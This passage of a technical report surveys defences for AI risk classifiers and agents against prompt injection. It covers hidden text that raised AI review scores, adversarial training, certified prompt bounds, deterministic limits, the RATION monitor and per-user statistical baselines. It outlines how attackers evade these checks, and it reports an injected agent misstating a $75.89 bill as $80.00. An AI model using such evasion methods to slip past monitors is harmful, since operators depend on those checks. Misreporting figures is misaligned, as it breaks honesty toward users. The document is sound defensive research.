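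A risk classifier also has an advantage over an essay grader, because an attempt to influence its verdict is itself evidence of risk. Essay criteria don't cover manipulation, so a grader that detects an inserted instruction has no rule for marking the essay down. Treating manipulation as evidence may be why most of the models in Cloudflare's test flagged more scripts once analysts had added a lot of reassuring text.

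The emoji experiment is the most direct measurement because the models were judging safety and the attack made them miss more unsafe content, though it used answers written by other models rather than users' requests. Jawad and colleagues instead measured how often classifiers overlook injected instructions meant for another model. With a plain prompt, gpt-5.4-mini missed 38 percent of them, while Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, missed 94 percent. Nobody had adapted those texts to the classifiers, so these were ordinary detection failures, and an attacker who tuned the text could presumably cause more.

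### Separating the request from the instructions

The simplest defence is to mark where the request begins and ends, and to tell the model that everything in between is material to judge. The essay experiment shows that quotation marks alone are not enough.

Xin and colleagues tested an explicit warning on DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that reviews scientific papers. They trained a second model to write hidden text that raises the ratings. Without an attack, the reviewer accepted 30.1 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected. Hidden text raised this to 48.3 percent, and adding the warning lowered it only to 43.6 percent.

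Al Masoud and colleagues review RobustJudge, which tested 15 attacks and seven defences and found that changing the prompt template alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An operator can therefore gain some robustness by testing several templates against known attacks before choosing one.

Developers can also train a model to treat marked text as data, using methods such as StruQ and SecAlign. Even if this training worked perfectly, it would stop only attacks that rely on instructions in the marked text. A false business reason could still lower the score, because the classifier is supposed to consider information about the request.

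Another option is to inspect the request before the classifier reads it. Against JudgeDeceiver, three detection methods missed 40 to 100 percent of the attacks. Two defences did best in RobustJudge. One splits the text into tokens differently, which disrupts carefully tuned attacks but also makes the judge worse at ordinary inputs. The other uses a second language model as a detector, which is expensive and exposes another model to the attacker's text.

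### Constrained replies and safe defaults

An operator can require a one-word answer or take the score directly from the model's numbers for "unsafe" and "safe", as in the formula given earlier. Both methods leave less output for an attacker to disrupt, but they don't change which answer is more likely, so a false reason that misleads the classifier will still produce the wrong label in the right format. A one-word limit also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before the verdict, which Karjus and colleagues asked their graders to do.

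Some replies will still fail. Let e be the share of malicious requests that produce no readable result, and m the missed-attack rate among the rest. The overall missed-attack rate is then

- e + (1 − e)m, if the software allows requests without a result;
- (1 − e)m, if it sends them to review.

With e at 4 percent and m at 5 percent, the two rates are 8.8 and 4.8 percent. If an attacker can make the reply fail every time, e rises to 100 percent, and the rates become 100 and 0 percent.

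Treating errors as high risk is therefore the safer default, but reviewers then also receive harmless requests that fail, and during an outage they receive every request. An attacker who can cause failures at will could flood the reviewers, so the operator should also count failures per account.

The model's provider can also cause failures. In tests by Jawad and colleagues, the provider's content filter rejected three items from one test set. The team excluded those items from its results, but a working system has to handle every request.

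### Adversarial training

A defender can also train the classifier on attacks. Xin and colleagues did this with two models in turn. The attacking model writes eight versions of hidden text for each paper, and each version earns a reward equal to the rating it produces minus the rating of the clean paper:

r = s(attacked) − s(clean).

Training makes high-reward text more likely. The reviewing model then reads the attacked papers and learns to prefer the review it wrote for the clean version, y⁺, to the one it wrote under attack, y⁻. The training minimises

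−ln σ( β·ln[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β·ln[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π is the probability the model now gives to a review, π₀ is the probability it gave before this round, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The quantity falls as the clean review becomes more likely and the manipulated one less likely. The improved reviewer then becomes the target for the next round of attacks. The team ran three rounds on 500 papers from one conference and tested the result on 1,286 papers from another.

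The table gives the share of rejected papers that the reviewer wrongly accepted. This is the closest equivalent of a missed attack.

| Attacking model | No defence | Trained once | Trained in repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | – | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |

Repeated training undid between two-fifths and just over half of the damage. Repeated training was only 1 to 4 points better than training once, and the stronger attacker still did considerable harm. Papers near the acceptance threshold remained the easiest to push over it. After training, the attack changed the decision on 30 percent of borderline rejections but only 18 percent of clearly weak papers.

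Part of the gain comes from the trained reviewer being stricter. Against the Qwen3-4B attacker, the reported error rates imply that the undefended reviewer accepted about 57 percent of all papers and the trained one about 48 percent. The trained reviewer also rejected 34 percent of good papers, compared with 26 percent for the undefended one. Raising the undefended reviewer's acceptance threshold would have had a similar effect. But training also slightly improved the ranking of papers, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The undefended reviewer wasn't very accurate, with a correlation with human scores of 0.354, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and training raised this to 0.409.

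The method trains the model to be consistent, so it can't correct a judgement that was wrong before the attack. If a risk classifier already gave a plainly worded malicious request a score of 0.05, for example, the request would keep that score. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. The attacks, however, transferred to other models. Text written by a model trained only against DeepReviewer raised the average rating given by Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 5.24 to 7.41 out of 10, and the average given by GPT-5.4 from 5.56 to 6.17.

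### What trained defences learn

Li and colleagues examined whether trained defences detect malicious intent or only the typical appearance of an attack. They applied StruQ and SecAlign to two open model families, Llama 3 and Mistral, then tested the resulting models only on harmless prompts, changing one feature at a time.

In one test, researchers put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second ones. Without the defence, it refused 0.5 and 4 percent respectively. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1 and 89.6 percent. In the training data, the malicious part of an attack tended to come later in the prompt, and the models had apparently learned to treat whatever came second as suspect.

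Adding a single word common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percent, while other technical terms of similar length did not. Accuracy dropped by up to 40 percent on subjects missing from the training data.

All of these errors are false alarms, and the experiments didn't measure missed attacks. But a model that relies on position and vocabulary can also miss attacks, because an attacker can put the malicious part first and avoid the usual words. A high detection rate on standard attack collections doesn't rule out this weakness, since those collections contain the patterns the model relies on. Operators can test their classifier with harmless requests that look like attacks and malicious requests that don't.

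### Prompts with a certified bound on missed attacks

Jawad and colleagues approach the problem from the statistical side. The operator chooses the highest acceptable missed-attack rate, α, and a small probability of error, δ. The procedure then looks for a classifier prompt whose true missed-attack rate M satisfies

Pr( M ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and which blocks as few harmless requests as possible.

The simpler of their two procedures starts with 20 candidate prompts, written by an automatic optimiser using training data. It runs each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks and counts the misses, k out of n. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the procedure calculates an upper limit, U, which is the value that solves

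Pr( at most k misses in n attacks, if the true rate is U ) = δ / 20.

The division by 20 accounts for the higher chance that at least one candidate looks good by luck when there are 20 instead of one. The procedure keeps every prompt with U at or below α and picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

With fewer labelled attacks, a prompt must miss a much smaller share of them to be certified. With δ at 10 percent, a prompt tested on 903 attacks can be certified at a missed-attack rate of 10 percent only if it misses no more than 67 of them, or 7.4 percent. On 149 attacks, the size of the smaller of the study's two injection sets, it may miss only five, or 3.4 percent. This procedure certified no prompt in four of twelve settings.

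The second procedure uses the results for one prompt to write the next. This would normally invalidate the statistics, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the test data. To prevent this, the procedure releases only limited information about each result and stops when a fixed allowance runs out. It certified a prompt in all twelve settings. The table shows its results for gpt-5.4-mini on the larger set of injections.

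| Permitted missed-attack rate | Measured missed-attack rate | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (plain prompt) | 38% | 7% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% |

The bound held on data of the same kind. The team re-split the data 50 times at each of two risk levels, and all 99 prompts the procedure certified stayed within their limit on new examples.

These limits are much looser than a defence against a persistent attacker needs. Keeping the risk low over 100 attempts requires a missed-attack rate of about 0.05 percent, as calculated earlier. To certify that rate when choosing among 20 candidate prompts, an operator would need one that missed none of about 10,600 labelled attacks.

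### How an attacker can escape the bound

The guarantee assumes that future attacks are independent random draws from the same population as the test attacks. Jawad and colleagues say that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. A prompt with a missed-attack rate of 5 percent still misses some kinds of attack, and an attacker who finds one can send only that kind.

The possible damage depends on how far the mix of attacks changes. If no kind of attack becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test data, the missed-attack rate can rise by at most the same factor:

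new rate ≤ w · α.

With α at 10 percent, an attack mix in which some kinds are three times as common as in the test data could push the rate to 30 percent. For attacks absent from the test data, w has no upper limit and the guarantee provides no bound. Very long inputs are an example, since Jawad and colleagues excluded injection texts of more than 2,000 characters. The models in the study also give the same answer every time to the same input, so a wording that gets through once will work again.

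The team did some testing against repeated attempts. They took 30 malicious texts, prepared up to 100 altered versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier allowed any version. With gpt-4o-mini and prompts from two ordinary optimisers, the attack success rate reached 80 percent, within 40 versions for one prompt and within 100 for the other. With the prompt certified at 10 percent, no more than 7 percent of attacks succeeded.

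That is a large difference, but the 7 percent is only two of 30 texts, and a true rate of almost 20 percent could produce the same result. The team prepared the versions in advance, so the simulated attacker learned nothing from each refusal. The prompt achieved the 7 percent rate by being very strict, and it blocked 42 percent of harmless texts in the main test.

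## What can deterministic rules guarantee that a classifier cannot?

Jawad and colleagues certified prompts with a bound on missed attacks, but the bound holds only while future attacks resemble the test attacks. A deterministic rule can provide a guarantee without that condition. For example, software that sends every export above 500 records to review does so whatever wording an attacker uses, tested or not. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the rule checks.

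### Rules about words and rules about actions

A text-pattern rule searches the request for certain words or phrases. The company might send every request containing "all customer records" to review. The rule never misses that phrase, but an employee can ask for the same data without triggering it by writing "everyone in the client database". Rewording takes little effort, and synonyms alone got most of the spam past the ordinary filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested. Pattern rules also flag harmless text, such as a question about how to report a colleague who exported all customer records.

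A fact rule checks what the request would do, for example how many records would leave, who would receive them, or whether the account has permission. Let x be the wording of a request and r(x) the number of records in the export that the assistant prepares in response. The rule is

review if r(x) > 500.

The wording can change r(x), because the assistant reads it to decide what to export. But an export of 600 records goes to review whatever reason, instruction or disguise came with it. For such exports, the miss probability q in the earlier formula for repeated attempts is zero, so the chance of at least one success remains zero however many times an attacker tries.

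The rule guarantees only a review, and a plausible story may still persuade the reviewer. It also does nothing about the request for 400 records. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest using rules for explicitly restricted actions and a language model for ambiguous ones. This division is sensible, but they illustrate it with an invented email assistant and don't test it.

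### Cleaning the text before matching

Pattern rules remain useful for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers, access keys or a known piece of malicious code. They work better if the software first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. Typical steps are changing capitals to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces, removing invisible characters and replacing decorative letters with plain ones. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a numeric code, defines procedures for some of these steps. Look-alike letters from different alphabets need a separate table.

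After these steps, "ALL  Customer Records" matches the rule. "Everyone in the client database" still doesn't, because normalisation undoes changes in spelling but not in phrasing. It can also merge characters that are distinct in another language. Operators can avoid damaging the request by matching against a normalised copy and keeping the original.

### Limits per action and in total

The 500-record rule looks at one export at a time. An employee can therefore make 25 exports of 20 records, which together move 500, and then carry on for as long as they like. To stop this, the software has to keep a running total. If T is the number of records the account has already exported in the current period, r the size of the next export and L the limit, the rule becomes

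review if T + r > L.

If L is 500 records a day, the 25 exports just fit and the 26th goes to review. If L is 100, the sixth export goes to review. Splitting an export into smaller pieces doesn't help the attacker, because the pieces add up to the same total.

With a limit on total exports, the company can also calculate the most records it could lose without a review. A limit of 500 a day lets one account export 15,000 records in 30 days, whereas an employee who exports 20 a day would export 600. If the count restarts at midnight, someone can export 500 records just before midnight and 500 just after. A rolling window that covers the last 24 hours prevents this.

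*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes such rules in a gateway that connects a company's staff to language models from several vendors. Each entry in a budget rule specifies the users it covers and any exemptions, the models it counts, a time window, a threshold and the actions to take.

Simultaneous requests can exceed a limit on a running total. Suppose an account with a 500-record limit has exported 480 records, and two requests for 20 arrive together. If both are checked against the total of 480, both pass and the total reaches 520. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the most an action could use before it starts. The system corrects the figure afterwards, or charges the full reserved amount if the outcome is unknown.

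Some quantities, such as the cost of a call to a language model, are unknown until the action is over. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a budget for such a quantity can stop the next call but can't stop a single call from overspending. The cost cut-off in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) has the same limitation. At its middle setting, it ends the session once spending passes $0.10, but the call that exceeded the limit has already run. If the limit is L and no call can cost more than c, total spending is at most L + c. A limit on record exports doesn't have this problem, provided the software counts the records before releasing them.

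### What the guarantee depends on

A rule protects only the routes it covers. If the assistant has a limit but the same employee can schedule a report or query the database directly, the attacker will use one of those routes instead. The safest place for the check is therefore the database, or another point that every export passes through. A narrow limit can be deliberate, as in the gateway described above, where a cap on one family of models leaves users free to work with the others. That suits a rule about spending but would be a serious gap in a rule about customer data. Tools that accept free-form commands create a similar gap, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because they give a rule few separate values to check.

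The values a rule checks must come from a source the attacker can't write to. The record count should come from the database and the identity from the login system. If the software takes the count from the assistant's own summary, anyone who misleads the assistant can also defeat the rule. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions, accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user says, never from the agent's claims. This protects against a confused or hijacked agent, but a malicious user can still lie. A statement such as "my manager approved this" should count only if the approval system confirms it.

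Finally, the software has to check the action it is about to carry out, not a description of it. A request may mention "the March accounts", and the assistant may call the result a small export, even though the database query it wrote matches 4,000 records. The check should run after the last step that can change the query and before any data leaves.

These conditions are easier to test than a classifier. The company can list every route and try to export 501 records through each one, without collecting attack wordings. Any export that gets through without review points to a specific, fixable fault.

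### A model that chooses the policy, and a monitor that enforces it

A single limit rarely suits every task. Five hundred records may be too few for an annual audit and far too many for a support ticket. RATION, a system by Du and colleagues, sets separate limits for each task an AI agent receives. A language model called the Provisioner reads the user's request and writes a policy before the agent starts. Ordinary software called the Risk Monitor then checks every tool call against that policy without using a model.

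| Rule | Where it comes from | Example | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | The request | Email only this address | Block |
| Limit per action | The request | At most $200 per transfer | Block |
| Total limit | The request | At most three emails | Block |
| Permitted tools | Past runs of similar tasks | Calendar tools for scheduling | Block |
| Behavioural threshold | Past runs of similar tasks | 17,000 tokens in total | Hold, and ask the agent to reconsider |

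The behavioural thresholds cover all tool calls, calls that change data or contact third parties, and tokens used. By default, each threshold is the level that 95 percent of harmless past runs did not exceed. These thresholds are deterministic, but they don't cap the agent's activity, because the monitor raises the threshold by half each time it holds a call. After four holds, the agent may do about five times as much as at the start.

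The team tested RATION on four public test sets in which planted text tries to make an agent act against the user's wishes.

| Test set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
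| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

DTap is the most informative of the four because it is the hardest and its agent ran on GPT-5.4, while the others used the older GPT-4.1. The team chose the older model partly because GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every attack in AgentDyn and AgentDojo even without a defence. With RATION on, attacks in DTap succeeded in 4 percent of customer-service cases, 35 percent of coding cases and 39 percent of medical cases. Free-form commands may explain some of the coding failures. The monitor checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving a wrong answer in its final message.

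Turning on the rules one group at a time shows which groups provide the protection. The figures are attack success rates, and those for DTap cover only its telecom tasks.

| Rules in force | AgentDyn | DTap (telecom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Permitted values and limits per action | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus total limits | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus behavioural thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

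Simple checks on single actions produced most of the reduction. Running totals more than halved what remained on AgentDyn but made little difference on the telecom tasks.

Because the rules don't depend on detecting malice, they can also stop accidents. In 12 tasks, the team made a requested web page unavailable. Ten of the undefended agents then did something unsafe, usually by probing other addresses on the site. With RATION, none did, but 12 tasks are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 22 percent.

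### What if the model that writes the policy is misled?

The Provisioner receives the user's request, a list of task categories and the descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages or files, so text planted in those can't reach it. Tool descriptions were the weak point, because attackers could alter them to mislead the agent, though not the Provisioner. Du and colleagues let automated attackers who knew the defence revise their text over as many as 200 runs per telecom task. Two methods succeeded 12.0 and 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for the original attacks, and every success relied on an altered tool description. In one case, the altered text told the agent to round bills up. The agent looked up the correct bill, for $75.89, which broke no rule, and then reported it as $80.00. When the team restored the descriptions from a trusted copy and reran both attacks,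 each succeeded 1.2 percent of the time.

RATION assumes that the user is honest. In the record-export example, the attacker writes the request, which undermines the rules taken from it. If the attacker asks for 400 records, the limit taken from the request is 400. The attacker can also influence which task category the Provisioner picks. A request that fits no category gets a fallback policy that permits every tool and applies the highest threshold found in any category.

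Errors make the policy looser too. If the Provisioner twice fails to name a valid category, RATION applies the fallback policy without any constraints from the request. If the category is valid but the constraints are still unusable after a second try, RATION applies only the category's rules. Sending unreadable results to review was the safer choice for a risk classifier, and it is safer here for the same reason.

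Du and colleagues inspected 100 category choices and found them all reasonable. They also found that changing the Provisioner's model changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Both checks used honest requests, and the study did not test a malicious user.

An operator can limit the damage with a rule that no model can change. If the operator sets one limit and the model proposes another, the software enforces the lower one:

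limit in force = min(operator's limit, model's limit).

If the operator's limit is 500, a misled model can set 10 or 400 but not 5,000, so the worst case is the same as with no model. A risk floor similarly limits how low the classifier's score can go.

### What strict rules cost

The comparison by Du and colleagues includes Tool Filter, a defence that picks a fixed set of tools based on the request before the agent reads anything else. On DTap, it cut attack success to 11.2 percent, a better result than RATION's, but the agent completed only 29 percent of ordinary tasks instead of 81 percent. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. Many tasks need a tool that only becomes apparent partway through, and a rule written in advance blocks it.

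Limits based on the wrong history do similar harm. When the team built RATION's policies for ASB from artificial requests instead of the real ones, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 80 to 48 percent. Attack success stayed at zero, so an operator tracking only that figure would have missed the drop.

A company can exempt an auditor who needs 5,000 records from the limit, but the auditor's account then becomes the best one to steal. Raising the limit temporarily instead keeps some protection in place. Exceptions also accumulate, and two rules may conflict for the same person. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* resolves such conflicts by ranking its rules, and an administrator can change a whole department's cap by editing one entry.

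Someone also has to maintain the rules. *NOMOS* argues that an earlier system with four handwritten checks merely moves the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who writes the policy. If a developer adds a new export tool and nobody updates the rules, the guarantee lapses without warning.

The company could instead have a language model compare each action with the written policy, but that model would also read the whole conversation, including anything an attacker wrote in it. In the NOMOS rebuild of a system of this kind, simulations took 74 percent longer on average, and the system needed 347 model calls across 250 simulated airline cases. A deterministic check takes microseconds and needs no model calls. RATION falls in between, with two extra model calls per task and, on the telecom tasks, about a third more tokens than the undefended agent.

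### Can rules detect gradual change?

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can stay within its permissions and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. They criticise stateless policy engines, which check each action without any record of earlier ones. In their main example, an attacker sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. The company requires a second approval at $5,000, so every transfer passes, even though they total $24,000.

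The arithmetic is right, but it counts only against rules without memory. A deterministic rule catches the attacker in the example by looking for three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. As written, the rule should stop the third transfer, but in the example it doesn't act until the fifth. The statistical drift detector's measure of change reaches only about 0.002 in the same example, well below the alarm threshold of 0.085.

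Their second example makes a stronger case for statistics. An agent that screens loan applications gradually goes from blocking 12 percent of applicants from a minority group to blocking 38 percent after 500 applications, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12 percent. No single decision breaks a rule, and there is no total to exceed. The problem shows up only when someone compares the two groups. A rule could make that comparison, but its author would have to know in advance which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow.

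Both examples are calculations with assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-alarm rates. Still, the record-export case has the same gap. With a limit of 100 records a day, an employee who has always exported about 20 can start exporting 90 a day without breaking any rule. Lowering the limit to 30 would catch this but would also stop colleagues whose work requires 90. To tell these people apart, the software needs a baseline of each person's normal exports.

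## How does a per-user behavioural baseline detect an unusual request?

A behavioural baseline sets a limit for each employee based on that person's own history. The software needs a feature to measure, a running average and measure of spread for that feature, and a rule for how far a new value may lie from the average.

### A running average and a running variance

Let x(t) be the number of records an employee exports on day t, and m(t) the average after that day. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) follows the formula

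m(t) = (1 − λ) · m(t−1) + λ · x(t),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest value. With λ at 0.1, an old average of 20 and a new value of 28 give 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28 = 20.8. The newest day has a weight of 0.1, the day before it 0.09, the day before that 0.081, and so on.

Half-life is an easier way to think about λ. The weight of an observation halves after

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ)

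further observations, which is about 6.6 at λ = 0.1. A half-life of 30 days needs a λ of about 0.023. A short half-life lets the baseline adapt quickly when someone changes jobs, but the average then rests on only a few days.

The spread needs a similar formula. Let d = x(t) − m(t−1) be the distance of the new value from the previous average. After the update, the data consist of the history, with weight 1 − λ and variance v(t−1), and a single new value with weight λ. The variance within the history contributes (1 − λ) · v(t−1). The distance between the history and the new value contributes λ(1 − λ) · d². Adding the two gives

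v(t) = (1 − λ)(v(t−1) + λd²).

The standard deviation is the square root of v. If the standard deviation was 5 before the day with 28 records, v rises from 25 to 28.26 and the standard deviation rises to 5.3.

NIDES, an intrusion-detection system that the research institute SRI International developed for the US Navy, uses exponential weights for past events. One reason, according to Javitz and Valdes (1994) in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, is that the software then has to store only two numbers per user for each feature. A fixed window would have required storing every event in it and setting a cut-off date, but user activity has no natural boundary between past and present. Javitz and Valdes recommend a half-life of 30 days for a user's long-term profile.

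### Compare first, then update

The software flags the day's exports if

x(t) > m(t−1) + k · √v(t−1),

where k is the number of standard deviations the operator allows. With an average of 20, a standard deviation of 5 and k = 3, the limit is 35 records. A request for 60 lies (60 − 20) / 5 = 8 standard deviations above the average, so the software flags it. A colleague with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 15 could export up to 135. The check can run at every request, using the day's total so far.

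The comparison has to use the mean and variance from before the new value arrived. If the software added the 60 records to the baseline first, the average would rise to 24 and the standard deviation to 12.9. The request would then lie only 2.8 standard deviations above the average and pass. A larger request would pass too, because the distance after updating is

(1 − λ)d / √((1 − λ)(v + λd²)),

which always stays below √((1 − λ)/λ). At λ = 0.1 that ceiling is exactly 3, so a detector with k = 3 would never raise an alarm, even for a million records. NIDES updates its long-term profiles once a day, usually around midnight, so it judges each day's activity against a profile that ends the day before.

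If daily exports followed a normal distribution, a user's exports on an ordinary day would exceed their average by more than three standard deviations about once in 741 days. In a company with 1,000 such employees, that means one or two false alarms a day for a single feature. Raising k to 4 would reduce this to about one a month. The real false-alarm rates will be higher because the average and variance are uncertain. At λ = 0.1, these estimates carry about as much information as (2 − λ)/λ = 19 equally weighted days.

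Instead of assuming a normal distribution, operators can use past data to choose a k that produces only as many alarms as they can investigate. Javitz and Valdes describe a security officer who asks to be notified only at a level that produces three false alerts a day. They still expect false alerts to outnumber real ones, because at least 99 percent of activity on a typical system is legitimate. Each alert should therefore include a reason, and a simple baseline can provide one, such as "60 records, normally about 20".

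### Small changes that add up

An employee who goes from 20 records a day to 28 will stay below the limit of 35 on most days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) catches such changes by adding up the daily excesses. Let μ and σ be a reference average and standard deviation, and let z(t) = (x(t) − μ) / σ. The sum starts at zero and follows

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − a).

The software raises an alarm when C(t) exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance a every day keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up, and the max keeps a quiet month from offsetting a later theft. Common settings are a = 0.5 and h = 5. At 28 records a day, z is 1.6, so the sum grows by 1.1 a day and passes 5 on the fifth day.

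The table gives the average number of days until an alarm, assuming exports are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and the reference average is fixed at 20.

| Average daily exports after the change | Single-day test (k = 3) | CUSUM (a = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | 741 | about 940 |
| 25 | 44 | 10 |
| 28 | 12 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 2 |

False alarms are about equally rare with both tests. CUSUM is much faster at detecting a small, lasting increase, while the single-day test is slightly faster for a moderate jump. Both catch 60 records on the first day. Someone who takes 8 extra records a day from this account gets about 100 before the single-day test raises an alarm, and about 40 before CUSUM does.

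These figures hold only if the reference doesn't follow the change. Suppose μ and σ come from the EWMA with λ = 0.1, and the employee exports exactly 28 records a day. The average moves towards 28, the daily excess shrinks, and the sum peaks at 4.9 on the 13th day, below the limit. The operator should therefore freeze the reference for a period or give it a much longer half-life. An attacker can also exploit a baseline that adapts.

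### Skewed counts and weekly rhythms

Export counts rarely follow a normal distribution. Many employees export little on most days and several hundred records when a report is due. To account for this, the baseline can use the logarithm of the count, x = ln(1 + records), so that it measures ratios instead of differences. For the employee who averages 20, the standard deviation on this scale is about 0.24. A request for 60 records is then 4.5 standard deviations above average instead of 8, and the limit at k = 3 rises from 35 to about 42 records.

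NIDES divides the range of a measure into 32 intervals and records how often the user's activity falls into each, so it doesn't have to assume any distribution. Javitz and Valdes illustrate this with a measure of how many events the system has logged for a user in the last few minutes. Of the past values, 1 percent lie between 0 and 10, 7 percent between 10 and 20, 35 percent between 20 and 40, 18 percent between 40 and 80, 28 percent between 80 and 160, and 11 percent between 160 and 320. For a new value between 40 and 80, NIDES adds the share of that interval to the shares of all rarer ones, which gives 37 percent. It then converts this to the number of standard deviations from the mean that would be equally unusual in a normal distribution, which is 0.9. A value below 10 scores 2.6, even though it is low, because this user's activity is almost never that low.

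The intervals also handle users who do two kinds of work. Someone who reads mail and runs large spreadsheets uses little computing time for the mail and a lot for the spreadsheets. A series of medium values would be unusual for that person, but a test based on the mean would miss it because the values would be close to the average.

This method needs a lot of data. At SRI, NIDES received about 2,000 log entries per user per day. A feature with one value a day and a 30-day half-life has the equivalent of only about 87 observations, or fewer than three per interval. The logarithm is therefore more practical for daily exports.

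Weekly rhythms cause a different error. If the employee exports about 20 records on working days and none at weekends, a single baseline settles at an average of about 14 and a standard deviation of about 10. The limit rises to 44 records, and an export of 20 on a Sunday looks normal. Separate baselines for working days and weekends fix both problems. Seven baselines, one for each day, would follow the week more closely, but each would receive only one value a week, so the half-life of 6.6 observations would last about six and a half weeks.

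The baseline also needs a way to measure the age of past activity. For most measures, NIDES counts events instead of elapsed time, so a profile doesn't fade over a weekend or a holiday. Its three measures of activity volume use clock time, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes, to detect bursts.

### Unfamiliar targets and tools

Customer tables, email recipients and tools have names instead of amounts, so the baseline stores how often each name occurs. The same EWMA formula gives each frequency, with x equal to 1 when the name occurs and 0 when it doesn't. NIDES compares the frequencies in the user's last few hundred events with those in the long-term profile.

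Names that a user has never used before have no past frequency to compare against. NIDES therefore groups them in a category called "new" and tracks how often anything new appears. In an example by Javitz and Valdes, new commands normally make up 0.1 percent of a user's activity, so 200 events should contain about 0.2 on average. The user then tries four new commands in 200 events. If new commands arrived at random at the usual rate, four or more would appear in about one in 18,000 batches of that size.

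A second category, "rare", groups files that the user seldom opens. An intruder who browses an account may open many of them once or twice, without any single file standing out. Together, these files might account for 30 percent of recent activity, compared with 1 percent in the user's profile, which is easy to detect. However, the grouping makes it harder to detect an intruder who keeps using a single rare file.

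NIDES examines each measure separately, so it misses unusual combinations of normal behaviour. Suppose someone works from 8 to 5 and opens a certain file every day in the hour after lunch. If the file is suddenly in heavy use at 9 a.m., NIDES does not flag this, because both the file and the hour are normal. Tracking pairs would solve this, but 100 commands and 1,000 files make 100,000 pairs, and most would occur too rarely to have a reliable frequency. An operator can still add a few pairs, such as customer table and time of day.

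### New users and peer groups

A new employee has no history from which to calculate an average or variance. NIDES can start a user's history at zero or near the mean for similar users. Javitz and Valdes also suggest one shared profile for a group whose job descriptions are so strict that everyone uses the computer in the same way.

A better method starts with the group and gives the person's own data more weight as they accumulate. Let n be the number of days observed, σ the typical day-to-day standard deviation of one person, and τ the standard deviation between the averages of different people in the group. The estimate is

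w · (own average) + (1 − w) · (group average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose the group averages 40 records a day, τ is 20 and σ is 5. On the first day, the new employee could resemble anyone in the group, so the expected value is 40 with a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or 20.6. The limit at k = 3 is therefore 102 records. If the employee exports 20 records on the first day, w becomes 0.94 and the limit falls to about 42. After five days averaging 20 records, the limit is about 37.

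The limit falls this quickly only because the calculation uses the group's σ, on the assumption that it fits the new employee. An employee with irregular work would trigger false alarms until the software had learned their own spread. The limit also depends on how the company groups its employees. If auditors and support staff share a group, τ is large and every new account gets a high first-day limit. A fixed rule can set a lower cap for new accounts during their first days.

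### Which features are independent of the classifier?

If the baseline were built on the classifier's risk scores, wording that evades the classifier would evade the baseline too. The software already has these scores, so they would be convenient to use, and the baseline would flag any request that scored unusually high for that user. But if an attacker gets a malicious request scored at 0.15, the baseline would not flag it for an employee whose requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.3.

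The probability that both checks miss an attack is

Pr(classifier misses) × Pr(baseline misses, given that the classifier missed).

Suppose the classifier misses 5 percent of attacks and the baseline misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the baseline uses the classifier's scores, it misses nearly every attack the classifier misses, and the combined miss rate stays near 5 percent. Such a baseline still has some use, because a run of scores just below the threshold may reveal someone testing different wordings, but it can't help once a wording gets a low score.

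The other features differ in what an attacker must do to make them look normal.

| Feature | Where the value comes from | What the attacker must do to look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Records exported | The database's own count | Take fewer records |
| Time of the request | The server's clock | Wait for the owner's usual hours |
| Customer tables and recipients | The query and the mail system | Use only familiar ones |
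| Tools called | The assistant's activity log | Avoid tools the owner doesn't use |
| Length or vocabulary of the request | The request text | Reword the request |
| Risk score | The classifier | Reword the request |

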